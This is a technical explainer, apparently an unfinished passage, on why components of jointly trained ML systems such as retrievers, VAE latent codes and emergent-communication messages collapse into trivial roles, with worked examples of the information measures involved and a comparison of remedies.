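# When one component of a jointly trained system collapses into a trivial role

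## What does it mean for a component to have a trivial role?

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) describes a system with two parts. A retriever picks passages from Wikipedia, and a generator, the language model BART, writes an answer from the question and the passages. In preliminary experiments on tasks such as story generation, the retriever came to return the same documents for every input, and the generator came to ignore them. The system then performed the same as BART alone.

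A component is a part of a trained system with its own intended job, like the retriever. Many machine-learning systems have several, such as an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that redraws it. Components can share weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). For example, one language model can write both a passage of reasoning and the answer that follows, and these count as separate components because their jobs differ. A component collapses into a trivial role when its output ends up uninformative, ignored or redundant after training, although its designers meant it to matter. This failure is easy to miss because the rest of the system often compensates well enough to keep the overall score respectable.

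### How components train together

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the system's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss would change if any one weight changed slightly. A training algorithm adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In joint training, it adjusts several components at once, based on how each affects a shared or linked objective.

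A component of a jointly trained system may have no target of its own. Lewis and colleagues gave their retriever no labels for which documents to fetch. Their loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole system assigned to the correct output, so the retriever's weights changed only to the extent that fetching different documents would have made that output more likely. This avoids the work of labelling documents, but it means the retriever's training signal comes through the generator. If the generator's output does not depend on the documents, swapping them doesn't change the loss, and the retriever's gradient is zero. If the documents never vary, the generator gains nothing by reading them, so the two failures reinforce each other.

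A state in which a component has a trivial role can be a local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, even if a very different setting would. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny et al., 2019) describes posterior collapse this way. In posterior collapse, an encoder's code has the same distribution for every input.

### Trivial roles and private codes

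A component is uninformative if its output hardly varies with the input, like the collapsed retriever. It is ignored if the rest of the system would do the same thing whatever the component output, even if that output is informative. It is redundant if it repeats information that the rest of the system already gets through a route around the component, called a bypass. A component can fit more than one of these descriptions.

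*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reports messages that were informative, ignored and redundant at once. Two agents played a game with randomly drawn payoffs, visible to both, and each could send the other a symbol before acting. After training, an agent's symbol carried information about its next action. On the smallest games, the measured dependence between symbol and action was 0.202. In a second pair, trained with every message scrambled before delivery so that it could not help, the dependence was 0.198. The symbols tracked the actions because one network computed both from shared internal layers. With separate networks, the dependence fell to 0.028.

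Meanwhile, the recipients hardly reacted to the messages. In 89.3% of the games with two actions per player, and 99.9% of those with eight, the effect of the message on the other player's action was within 2% of the lowest possible value. Lowe and colleagues also trained small networks to predict the opponent's action. These networks predicted about as well without the message as with it, because the payoffs already provided enough information to predict the action.

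A private code is a different problem, in which the rest of the system does use the component's output, but the output means something other than what a human reader would take it to mean. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to pick a caption that would let a listener identify one of two images. The captions were sentences that people had written about the target image, so they were fluent and true. In one test the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. A human could only guess, but the listener that had trained with the speaker picked correctly. The pair had evidently learned to attach some further meaning to the caption, perhaps that the hat was yellow or the pixels were darker.

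The gap between the trained listener's accuracy and people's grew as joint training changed more of the system. When only the caption-choosing part learned from the reward, humans identified the image 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When the image-processing networks of both agents also learned, the listener rose to 96% and humans fell to 88%. Agents that invented their own symbols were 98% accurate with each other but only 50% accurate with people, which is no better than chance.

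Invented symbols can stray far from any meaning a person would give them. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained a sender and receiver on photographs of things like beavers and bayonets, then tested them on random noise. The agents still succeeded 87 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so what the symbols conveyed did not depend on the picture containing an object. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that even translation agents first trained on ordinary language drifted dramatically away from English when they then learned from a task reward.

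Three other failures have similar names. In mode collapse, a generator produces only a few of the many kinds of output in its training data. In model collapse, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) mentions in passing, later models stop producing rare cases because they were trained on machine-generated data. In representation collapse, which *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) tries to rule out, a network maps different inputs to nearly the same internal vector, whether or not another component can take over its work.

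### Two measures of information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A message that copies a fair coin flip has 1 bit of mutual information with the flip. A message that has nothing to do with the flip has 0 bits.

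KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ].

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are equal. Its value can depend on their order. It is 0.74 bits from a fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time, and 0.53 bits in the opposite direction. The mutual information between two variables is the KL divergence from their joint distribution to the one they would have if they were independent.

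The output of an uninformative component has near-zero mutual information with the input. High mutual information shows only that a recipient could learn something about the input from the output, as the scrambled messages above illustrate.

### An example with two bits

Suppose the input is two fair, independent bits. The answer is their XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Knowing only one of the bits doesn't help predict the answer. A component sends a one-bit message to a module, which outputs the answer.

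| Case | Message | What the module receives | Accuracy | Loss | Accuracy with a coin flip as the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | second bit | first bit and message | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| B | always 0 | first bit and message | 50% | 1 bit | 50% |
| C | second bit | both bits and message, but the message has no effect | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the module assigns to the right answer. In case B the module can do no better than even odds, so the loss is 1 bit per example and we can see the collapse in it. We can't see the collapse in case C, because the loss is zero there even though the component supplies nothing that the module uses. The loss is also zero in case A, where the component supplies something indispensable.

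No statistic computed from observing A and C can distinguish them, because they generate identical data. If each row lists the first bit, the second bit, the message and the output, both systems produce the rows 0000, 0111, 1001 and 1110, each a quarter of the time. Replacing the message does distinguish them. If we flip it every time, the module in A gets every answer wrong, while the module in C gets every answer right.

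Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) give an example from trained models in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*. They generated data from a hidden variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with each observation, then trained the same encoder-decoder model under two objectives. Both versions reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but the encoder's code carried only 0.0002 nats under the standard objective, compared with 0.4999 under an objective that targeted a set amount of information.

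### Why use has to mean intervention

Replacing a component's output to see whether the system's output changes is an intervention. *Directed Information* (2026) defines an intervention in general as cutting a variable off from whatever normally produces it, assigning it a value, and leaving every other mechanism unchanged.

Conditional mutual information measures how much the message reveals about the output once the input is known, and it cannot show whether the message matters when the message is a fixed function of the input. Anyone who knows the whole input then already knows the message, so the message adds nothing. In case A the conditional mutual information is zero, even though all the module's information about the second bit comes through the message. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) shows that the same is true of causes in general. When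 one cause is a copy of another, conditioning on the original hides the copy's influence, however strong it is. This problem is common in neural networks, because most of their components are fixed functions of their input, or close to it.

Their alternative is to treat the connection between two parts as a wire and measure the effect of cutting it. After the cut, the receiving end gets values drawn at random with their usual frequencies, independently of the current input. In practice, one can do this by shuffling the recorded messages among the inputs. The strength of the connection is the KL divergence between the system's behaviour before the cut and after it. In case A, the module gives the right output with probability 1 before the cut and 1/2 after it, so the strength is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. In case C, the strength is 0.

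The same calculation shows that a message can be redundant without being ignored. In an altered version of case C, the module still receives both bits but computes its answer from the first bit and the message. The message remains redundant, since an engineer could delete the component, retrain the module and lose nothing. But the existing module does use the message, and the connection has a strength of 1 bit when measured by cutting the wire. Janzing and colleagues prove that the strength of such a connection equals the conditional mutual information, given the recipient's other inputs, plus a correction for the overlap between those inputs and the message. In the altered case, the conditional term is zero, so the correction accounts for the whole bit.

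The module's outputs have to be compared input by input, because an average can hide the message's effect. In case A, the module outputs 1 for half of the inputs when the message is forced to 0, and for a different half when it is forced to 1. The replacement value also matters. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail when its messages suddenly become zeros, even if they never carried anything useful, because it has not seen such inputs before. Shuffling the messages at least keeps to values the network has seen.

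Shuffling also misses potential influence in case B. Shuffling a constant changes nothing, so the measured strength is zero, yet the module might respond sharply if it ever received a 1. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the influence a variable has over its usual range from the influence it could have if someone pushed it outside that range. A constant message has no influence over its usual range but may have a good deal outside it.

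### When non-use does no harm

Sometimes a component goes unused because the task does not require it. On a set of search-engine questions, many of which Wikipedia cannot answer, Lewis and colleagues found that their model learned to fetch one fixed set of documents for the questions that retrieval was unlikely to help. This is a sensible policy here, although it resembles the collapsed retriever in the story-writing experiments. Lewis and colleagues took this as a sign that the model needed no separate way to decline retrieval.

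Ignoring a component can be harmless until conditions change. Xie and Alanwar tested a robot-control model in simulated scenes where the arrangement of objects revealed the task. The model still succeeded 97 to 100% of the time when they replaced the written instruction with gibberish, so it didn't need the instruction in those scenes. But when they gave it a valid instruction for a different task in the same scene, it carried out the new task in 0 to 1% of trials and kept doing the old one. In a scene that supported ten different goals, where only the instruction could identify the right one, the same architecture followed the swapped instruction 97% of the time.

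A component's trivial role may be hard to detect from ordinary benchmark scores. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model that never received instructions succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that did. Because the gap is so small, we can tell almost nothing from the score about whether the second model would follow an unfamiliar instruction.

An unused component can also matter when accuracy doesn't suffer, if people rely on it for something else. Lewis and colleagues list, as one advantage of retrieval, that people can inspect the knowledge a system draws on. In the collapsed system, a reader who checked the retrieved passages would be reading documents that had no effect on the answer.

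## Why do variational autoencoders stop using their latent code?

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of an encoder and a decoder that are trained together. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a latent code, a short list of numbers. The decoder turns the code back into a probability distribution over inputs. People use trained VAEs to generate new data by decoding random codes, and to get compact descriptions of existing data from the encoder. In posterior collapse, the encoder gives every input the same distribution of codes, which makes the descriptions worthless.

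Sometimes a collapsed VAE is the best solution to the training objective, so even perfect training would end there. In other cases a better solution exists, but training fails to reach it. Better training can fix only the second kind of collapse.

### The training objective

The code z has a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, that does not depend on the input x. It is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. The decoder defines p(x|z), the probability of an input given a code. Together, the prior and decoder give each input the probability p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz. Training should make this probability high for real data, but the integral over all possible codes is usually too hard to compute.

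The encoder gets around this difficulty. For each input it outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension of the code. These define a normal distribution q(z|x), and the decoder receives a random draw from it. By Bayes' rule, p(x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(z|x), where p(z|x) is the exact posterior, the distribution of codes that could have produced x according to the decoder. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z|x), and averaging over codes drawn from the encoder gives

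log p(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − D(q(z|x)‖p(z)) + D(q(z|x)‖p(z|x)).

The last term is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. Dropping it leaves a quantity that can't exceed log p(x), the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − D(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

VAE training adjusts the encoder and decoder to raise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is a reconstruction term minus a penalty on the code. The reconstruction term is high when the decoder recovers the input well from its code. The penalty is zero if the encoder outputs the prior for every input, and it grows as the codes become more specific.

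Averaged over the data, the KL penalty equals the mutual information between input and code plus the KL divergence from q(z) to the prior, where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Each nat of information in the code therefore adds at least one nat to the penalty, so encoding it improves the objective only if the reconstruction term improves by more than the penalty grows.

### Decoders that can do without the code

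According to He and colleagues, the first detailed account of posterior collapse came in 2016, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues built a VAE for text with an LSTM as its decoder. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one step at a time, and this one predicts each word from the words before it. During training it sees the true preceding words, which already provide much of the information a code could give about the next word, so it can predict that word without relying on the code. PixelCNN, a decoder that predicts each pixel of an image from earlier pixels, can ignore the code in the same way.

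Suppose such a decoder can match the data distribution exactly without a code. If the encoder outputs the prior for every input, the KL cost is zero and the ELBO equals log p(x). No other solution has a higher average ELBO, because the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), and no model can give the data a higher average log-probability than their true distribution does. A VAE that uses its code can equal this average only if the encoder's distribution matches the exact posterior, since any mismatch lowers the ELBO. Xi Chen and colleagues analysed collapse this way in 2017, as a property of the objective, and one of their remedies was to give the decoder a degraded view of the input.

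Real decoders don't match their data exactly, but they can come close enough that the code helps little. He et al. trained an LSTM language model and a VAE with an LSTM decoder on texts from Yahoo. The language model's average loss per text was 328.0, and the VAE's was 329.0. The VAE's KL term was 0.0, and its code carried 0.0 nats of information. Like the system with the collapsed retriever, the VAE had become a language model with an unused component.

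### The threshold in a linear model

A simple decoder needs the latent code more because it can't predict one part of the input from another. We can calculate exactly how much in a linear model.

Let x be a single number with mean 0 and variance L. The encoder sends z, a multiple of x plus random noise of variance v, scaled so that z has variance 1 like the prior. The decoder predicts x as a multiple of z and treats its errors as normal with variance s². The noise makes up a share v of the variance of z, so even the best prediction of x from z leaves an average squared error of Lv. Apart from a constant, the average loss is

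J(v) = Lv/(2s²) − (β/2) ln v.

The first part is the reconstruction loss, and the second is the KL term multiplied by a weight β. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a model with any other weight is called a β-VAE. The slope of J is L/(2s²) − β/(2v), which is zero at v = βs²/L. If L is greater than βs², this value is below 1, and the code carries ½ log(L/(βs²)) of information. If L is at most βs², J keeps falling until v reaches 1, where the code is pure noise.

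With L = 4, s² = 1 and β = 1, the best v is ¼ and the code carries ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. This lowers the reconstruction loss from 2 to 0.5 nats, which more than offsets the 0.69-nat penalty. At β = 2, the best code carries half a bit. At β = 5, a one-bit code would still lower the reconstruction loss by 1.5 nats, but its penalty would be 3.47 nats. The penalty also exceeds the reduction for any smaller amount of information, so the best code carries none.

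Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, derived the same threshold for linear models with any number of dimensions. They split the data into principal components, the directions along which the data vary independently. The best model encodes only directions with variance above βs², up to the number of dimensions in its code. The width of the prior makes no difference. They point out that losing some directions can help by removing noise from the representation.

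They also tested the threshold on small nonlinear networks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the three largest variances along any direction were 5.12, 3.74 and 3.25, and the code collapsed completely at a β of about 5. A collapse near 5 fits the threshold only if these figures are variances, though the paper presents them as square roots of variances. As β rose and the code lost one direction after another, the generated digits became blurrier and more alike.

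Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, studied nonlinear networks in the collapsed state. They found that no small change to the encoder's and decoder's outputs would raise the ELBO if βs² exceeded the largest variance in the data. They call this a phase transition, by analogy with physics, because the KL divergence falls to zero at a critical value and stays there, and its rate of change shifts abruptly at that point. Similarly, in the linear formula, ½ log(L/s²) falls as s² rises and reaches zero at s² = L, where it has a kink.

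Their experiments agree well with the prediction. On artificial data with a largest variance of 1, the KL term vanished when s² reached 1. On downsized greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, it vanished near the predicted 23.78. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a convolutional β-VAE collapsed near the predicted β of 22.15. Li and colleagues describe the criterion as independent of architecture, but their proof covers only small changes around the collapsed state and treats the data as normally distributed after rescaling. It also assumes that the decoder has normally distributed errors of fixed variance, so it does not apply to LSTM or PixelCNN decoders.

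In many VAEs, training also adjusts s². Wang and Ziyin report that James Lucas and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as a cure for collapse, but it doesn't always work. In the example with L = 4, letting s² vary adds a term ½ ln s² to the loss. The model with a one-bit code and s² = 1 has a loss of 0.5 + 0.69 + 0 = 1.19 nats. A model with no code and s² = 4 has a loss of 0.5 + 0 + 0.69, also 1.19 nats. The decoder can fit a single normally distributed number perfectly well by modeling all of its variation as noise.

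The code becomes useful again if the data have a second direction with variance 1 and the decoder must use one noise level for both. Without a code, the best s² is the average of the two variances, 2.5, and the loss is 1.92 nats. A code for the first direction reduces the loss to 1.69. Wang and Ziyin show more generally that an ordinary VAE with a learned noise level can still collapse completely on some data, and that a β below 1 prevents this.

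### When training misses a better solution

He and colleagues looked for the cause of collapse in the order of events during training. They rewrote the ELBO as

ELBO = log p(x) − D(q(z|x)‖p(z|x)),

which follows from the first equation above. In this form, the encoder affects the ELBO only by matching or failing to match the exact posterior. At the start of training, code and input are almost independent. When the decoder begins to respond to the code, the exact posterior moves away from the prior, and the encoder has to follow. If it follows too slowly, the mismatch grows, and training can also reduce the mismatch by making the decoder less responsive to the code. Once the decoder ignores the code and the encoder outputs the prior, the gradient offers no way back.

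To observe this, He and colleagues trained a VAE with a one-dimensional code on artificial sequences of ten symbols. For 500 sequences, they tracked the mean of the exact posterior and the encoder's mean. All the means began near zero. The exact means then spread out, so the decoder had started to use the code, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. Eventually the exact means returned to zero as well. The researchers then changed the schedule so that the encoder trained almost to convergence before each decoder update. With this schedule, the two sets of means spread out together and roughly agreed at the end of training.

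On the Yahoo texts, the new schedule raised the information in the code from 0.0 to 3.0 nats and lowered the loss from 329.0 to 328.2. On Yelp reviews, it lowered the loss from 358.3 to 356.9, compared with 358.1 for a language model without a code. The architecture and objective were unchanged, so the collapsed VAEs were not the best solutions available. The benefit was small, though, and on Yahoo the VAE that used its code still did slightly worse than the plain language model.

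Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, separate five situations that people call posterior collapse:

| Situation | Is collapse the best solution? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code has more dimensions than the data need | Yes, for the spare dimensions | Harmless; the other dimensions carry the information |
| The decoder's noise level, or β, is too high | Yes, at that setting | Poor reconstructions |
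| The decoder learns a flexible noise level that depends on the code | Yes, but a degenerate one | Unlimited probability density on one data point and poor reconstructions of almost all others |
| The decoder can model the data without the code | It can be | Good likelihood, poor reconstructions |
| A deep network settles in a bad local minimum | No | Poor reconstructions and an uninformative code |

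Their paper focuses on the last row. For a linear decoder with normal errors, every local minimum of the loss is also a global one. Dai and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small departure from linearity can create local minima that are not global. Their decoder outputs zero unless its internal signal exceeds a cutoff. Near the collapsed state, the signal almost never exceeds it, so a small increase in the decoder's weights hardly affects the output and doesn't improve reconstruction enough to offset the penalty for using the code.

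The proof uses two data points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose variance along the line between them is 2. In the collapsed state, the decoder's best noise variance is 1. This is half the threshold, yet no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Li and colleagues' criterion therefore can't guarantee that a VAE below the threshold will escape collapse. They assume the decoder's output can change in any direction, but a real decoder can make only the changes its weights allow.

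The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Dai and colleagues trained plain autoencoders, with no KL term and no noise, on Fashion-MNIST with between 1 and 10 hidden layers. The reconstruction error on the training data first fell with depth and then rose. A deeper network can represent whatever a shallower one can, so the rise must come from a failure of training. Convolutional networks behaved the same way on colour photographs, as did networks with skip connections, which pass signals around some layers.

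A poor fit then leads to collapse by raising the threshold. When a VAE learns its noise level, the best s² equals the average squared error of its reconstructions, so a network that reconstructs badly has a high s², and directions worth encoding fall below it. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, deeper VAEs had larger errors and more dimensions whose variance was close to the prior's. Depth changed along with the error, so these experiments can't separate the two effects, but they do show that removing the KL term would not have made the deepest networks fit well.

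Another explanation concerns only the decoder. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, describe how Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021) connected collapse to non-identifiability. A latent code is non-identifiable when different codes give the same distribution over data. If all codes give the same distribution, then p(x|z) = p(x), and by Bayes' rule the exact posterior equals the prior. Even a perfect encoder could then extract no information about the code from the input. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues proposed a decoder that never maps two codes to the same output.

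This account describes the state that the others lead to more than it competes with them. It places the problem in the fitted model rather than in the ELBO or the encoder, but it doesn't explain why training produced a decoder that doesn't use the code.

### Does a learned encoder variance cause collapse?

Wang and Ziyin compared a linear VAE that learns its encoder variance with one whose variance stays fixed at the prior's value. The threshold for collapse was the same in both, so they concluded that a learned variance is not a cause of collapse. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about the same kind of model in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*.

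Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a code has two dimensions but only one direction in the data is worth encoding. If both dimensions have the same fixed noise, the encoder can send the signal through one dimension or split it between them with the same loss. When it splits the signal, neither dimension matches the prior, so neither has collapsed. If the encoder can learn a separate variance for each dimension, the best solution puts the whole signal in one dimension and leaves the other identical to the prior.

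Dang and colleagues trained linear VAEs with five-dimensional codes on MNIST, at a β chosen so that only two directions in the data were worth encoding. Three code dimensions collapsed in the model with learned variance, and none collapsed in the model with fixed variance. But by their theorem, the fixed-variance model also encodes only two directions, which it spreads over all five dimensions. If no direction is worth encoding, the code is uninformative in both models.

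Learning the encoder variance gives the same threshold as fixing it at the prior's value of 1, but it contributes to collapse when compared with fixing it at a lower value. Dang and colleagues' formula implies that fixing the variance at ¼ instead of 1 lowers the threshold from βs² to βs²/4. When the variance is learned, training can raise the noise in a weak dimension until no information gets through, which a low fixed variance prevents.

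### Conditional and hierarchical models

Dang and colleagues extended the linear analysis to two other kinds of VAE. One is the conditional VAE, which generates an output y from a given input x, for example the missing part of a picture from the part that remains. Its decoder receives both x and the code, so the code is useful only for information about y that x doesn't provide.

The threshold from the simple linear model still applies, but L is now the variance of y that remains after the best linear prediction from x. If y has variance 4 and its correlation with x is 0.5, the remaining variance is 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3. With s² = 1 and β = 1, the code carries ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits. If the correlation is 0.9 instead, the remaining variance is 0.76, which is below the threshold, so the code collapses.

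To see whether this extends to nonlinear networks, Dang and colleagues trained conditional VAEs to complete a digit from its bottom-left quarter, using separate models for 1s, 9s and 7s. The input left the least variance unexplained for 1s, more for 9s and the most for 7s. The model for 1s had the most collapsed dimensions, followed by those for 9s and 7s. They suggest reducing the correlation between input and output as a remedy. However, an unused code is harmless when the input determines the output.

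A hierarchical VAE has several layers of code. In the two-layer version, the encoder computes a first code from the input and a second code from the first, and the decoder reverses these steps. One KL term, with weight β₁, penalises differences between the first code and the decoder's prediction of it from the second. Another, with weight β₂, penalises differences between the second code and the prior.

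Lowering β₂ protects the second code, as expected from the linear threshold. Surprisingly, raising β₁ protects it too. The first KL term works as a reconstruction loss for the second code, so a higher β₁ puts more weight on predicting the first code accurately. Nonlinear networks trained on MNIST responded in the same way, and a low β₁ gave blurry images. If the second code collapses completely, the model becomes an ordinary VAE. Dang and colleagues conjecture that in deeper hierarchies a collapsed layer makes all the layers above it inactive.

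Learned variance also matters here. When the noise was fixed in the first code and learned in the second, directions that fell below the threshold produced collapsed dimensions in the second code but not necessarily in the first. When the noise was fixed in both, both codes could be free of collapsed dimensions.

### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies either make the code cheaper, make it more necessary to the decoder, or change the course of training. He and colleagues' results on the Yahoo texts allow a comparison of several:

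| Model | Loss | KL cost | Information in code (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no code | 328.0 | – | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| β = 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| β = 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 |
| Convolutional decoder (earlier work) | at most 332.1 | 10.0 | not reported |
| Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Extra encoder updates and annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

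Bowman and colleagues introduced KL annealing, which starts training with a low weight on the KL term and gradually raises it to 1. Use of the code is therefore only lightly penalized while the encoder and decoder are learning to use it. Annealing is easy to try, but it leaves the final objective unchanged, so it can't prevent collapse that is optimal at full weight. In the Yahoo experiments, annealing alone had no effect on the code. Dai and colleagues add that annealing can't fix a deep network that reconstructs badly even without a KL term.

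A permanently low β keeps the penalty on using the code small and reliably increases the information the code carries, but the model then fits the data less well. Generation starts from codes drawn from the prior, and at a low β the encoder's codes can drift away from the region the prior covers, so the decoder gets little training on the codes it will have to decode. At β = 0.2, the loss on Yahoo was 3.2 higher than the ordinary VAE's. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, it rose from 89.4 to 106.0.

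A weaker decoder relies more on the code. A convolutional text decoder that sees fewer of the preceding words has to get more from the code, and its KL term in the table is 10.0. However, it also loses some of the LSTM's ability to predict text, and its loss is about 4 higher than the plain language model's.

Extra encoder updates avoid these sacrifices because they don't change the model or the objective, but they slow training. It took 2.2 times as long as usual on Yahoo and Omniglot, and 3.7 times as long on Yelp. Fewer updates were less effective. On Yelp, the code carried 1.0 nat with 10 encoder updates per decoder update, compared with 2.8 nats with 50.

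The method also seems to work well only when the encoder's lag is the main problem. When Song and colleagues applied it to image models, the share of active dimensions (those whose average code varies noticeably between inputs) rose from 13% to 16% on Fashion-MNIST and stayed at 6% on Omniglot.

Free bits sets a minimum KL penalty for each dimension. Reducing the KL below this minimum doesn't lower the loss, so the penalty doesn't push the dimension all the way to the prior. Practitioners must choose the minimum, and Demisse (2026) notes in *λ-VAE* that the gradient changes abruptly there.

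Free bits also controls the wrong quantity. An encoder that gave every input the same code distribution, with mean 3 and variance 1, would have a KL cost of 4.5 nats, enough to satisfy almost any minimum, but its code would contain no information about the input. He and colleagues saw a milder form of this on Yelp. Early in training with annealing, the KL cost rose while the mutual information between input and code stayed small, and the model later collapsed. Even high mutual information wouldn't show that the decoder uses the code. Showing that requires intervening on the code, or at least measuring how the decoder's output responds to it.

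Song and colleagues' method acts on the decoder's response more directly. It decodes a code, passes the output through the encoder and penalises the difference between the original code and the recovered one. If the decoder ignored the code, the encoder couldn't recover it. Unlike the 2021 remedy, this works with any decoder architecture. It is also meant to keep nearby codes distinguishable, because a decoder that uses the code can still change its output only slightly when the code changes.

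A lower bound on the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the prior supports the method. For a one-dimensional code, the bound is ½ ln(1 + κ²/s²), where κ is the smallest rate at which the output changes with the code. In the linear example with L = 4, κ² is 3 and s² is 1, so the bound is 0.69 nats. The bound holds on average over inputs but is too high for some of them. For x = 0, the divergence is 0.32 nats, which is still above zero and so rules out exact collapse.

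On Omniglot, the new penalty raised the share of active dimensions from 6% to 86%. A β-VAE with β = 0.1 reached 85%, but its KL term was 30.1, compared with 7.8 for the new method. However, the β-VAE's code carried more information, an estimated 3.9 nats compared with 3.3. The share of active dimensions can therefore improve more than the amount of information they carry.

Song and colleagues warn that the penalty can also lead training to settle on a solution in which the encoder recovers the codes from the decoder's output, but the VAE doesn't reconstruct the data. They gradually increase the penalty's weight to avoid this.

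Demisse's λ-VAE changes the noise in the code. Demisse argues that as a dimension gets noisier, the gradient from reconstruction can shrink faster than the gradient from the KL term. Past a certain point, the dimension then keeps getting noisier until it collapses. This is most likely with decoders such as PixelCNN. The λ-VAE adds noise with standard deviation σ^λ to each dimension, where σ is the encoder's own standard deviation and λ is at least 1, but it calculates the KL term as if the noise were still σ. Since σ is normally below 1, the decoder receives a less noisy code than the one used to calculate the KL term. A formula sets λ separately for each dimension and gives larger corrections to noisier ones, which moves the dimensions towards a similar variance.

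With σ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the actual noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the objective understates the KL term by 0.60 nats per dimension, so it is no longer a true lower bound on log p(x). If Demisse's published likelihood scores use the same calculation, they make the λ-VAE look better than it is. The method can also harm generation, because the decoder learns from codes that no longer follow the prior. On Omniglot, the setting with the best reconstruction score produced noticeably worse random samples than a milder setting.

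The results with a PixelCNN decoder on CIFAR-10 are informative despite the doubt about the likelihoods. The ordinary VAE and the λ-VAE had similar scores, at 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension (lower is better), but 378 of the ordinary model's 512 code dimensions had collapsed and none of the λ-VAE's had. A measure of how strongly the decoder's output responded to the code was 12.1 for the ordinary model and 75.0 for the λ-VAE. When both models redrew test images without seeing the true preceding pixels, the λ-VAE kept details specific to each image that the ordinary VAE lost.

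## Why do language models with retrieval ignore what is retrieved?

A language model with retrieval can draw on the documents that a retriever finds or on its parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its own weights. If its weights already hold most of the answers, the model can bypass the retriever and perform almost as well, like the LSTM decoder that predicts text without a latent code. If the retriever's only training signal comes through a model that ignores its documents, the retriever stops learning.

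### How a retriever learns from its reader

*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained a retriever jointly with a reader, which produces the output from an input and a retrieved document. The system learned by filling in missing words, such as "pound" in a sentence about the currency of the United Kingdom, without labels showing which documents would help.

For an input x, the retriever gives each document d a score f(d) and turns the scores into probabilities:

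p(d|x) = exp f(d) / Σ exp f(d′),

where the sum runs over all documents d′. The reader gives the correct output y a probability p(y|x,d), which may depend on the document. The whole system's probability for y is the average over documents:

p(y|x) = Σ p(d|x) p(y|x,d).

Training raises log p(y|x). Suppose the score of one document d rises slightly. Its probability grows at the rate p(d|x)(1 − p(d|x)), and the probability of every other document d′ shrinks at the rate p(d|x) p(d′|x). Adding up these effects, p(y|x) changes at the rate p(d|x) [p(y|x,d) − p(y|x)]. Dividing by p(y|x) gives the gradient of the logarithm:

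gradient on f(d) = p(d|x) [p(y|x,d) / p(y|x) − 1].

A document's score therefore rises if the correct output is more probable with that document than it is on average.

Suppose two documents each have a retrieval probability of 0.5, and the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 with the first and 0.2 with the second. The average is 0.4, so the gradients are 0.5 × (0.6/0.4 − 1) = +0.25 and 0.5 × (0.2/0.4 − 1) = −0.25, and training favours the first document. If the reader ignores the documents, the probability is 0.4 with either one and both gradients are zero. If its output depends only slightly on the documents, with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.38, the gradients are only ±0.025.

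By Bayes' rule, the probability of document d given the input x and correct output y is p(d|x) p(y|x,d) / p(y|x). The gradient is this posterior minus the retriever's prior, p(d|x). When the reader ignores the documents, the posterior equals the prior for every document, so the gradient is zero. The exact posterior also equals the prior in a collapsed VAE.

The formula also shows why a poor retriever improves slowly. Suppose one document makes the right answer certain but has a retrieval probability of 0.001, while all the others give the answer a probability of 0.4. The gradient on the useful document is only 0.0015. In practice, Guu and colleagues summed over only the highest-scoring documents, so a useful document outside that group had no direct effect on training.

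### How two parts make each other useless

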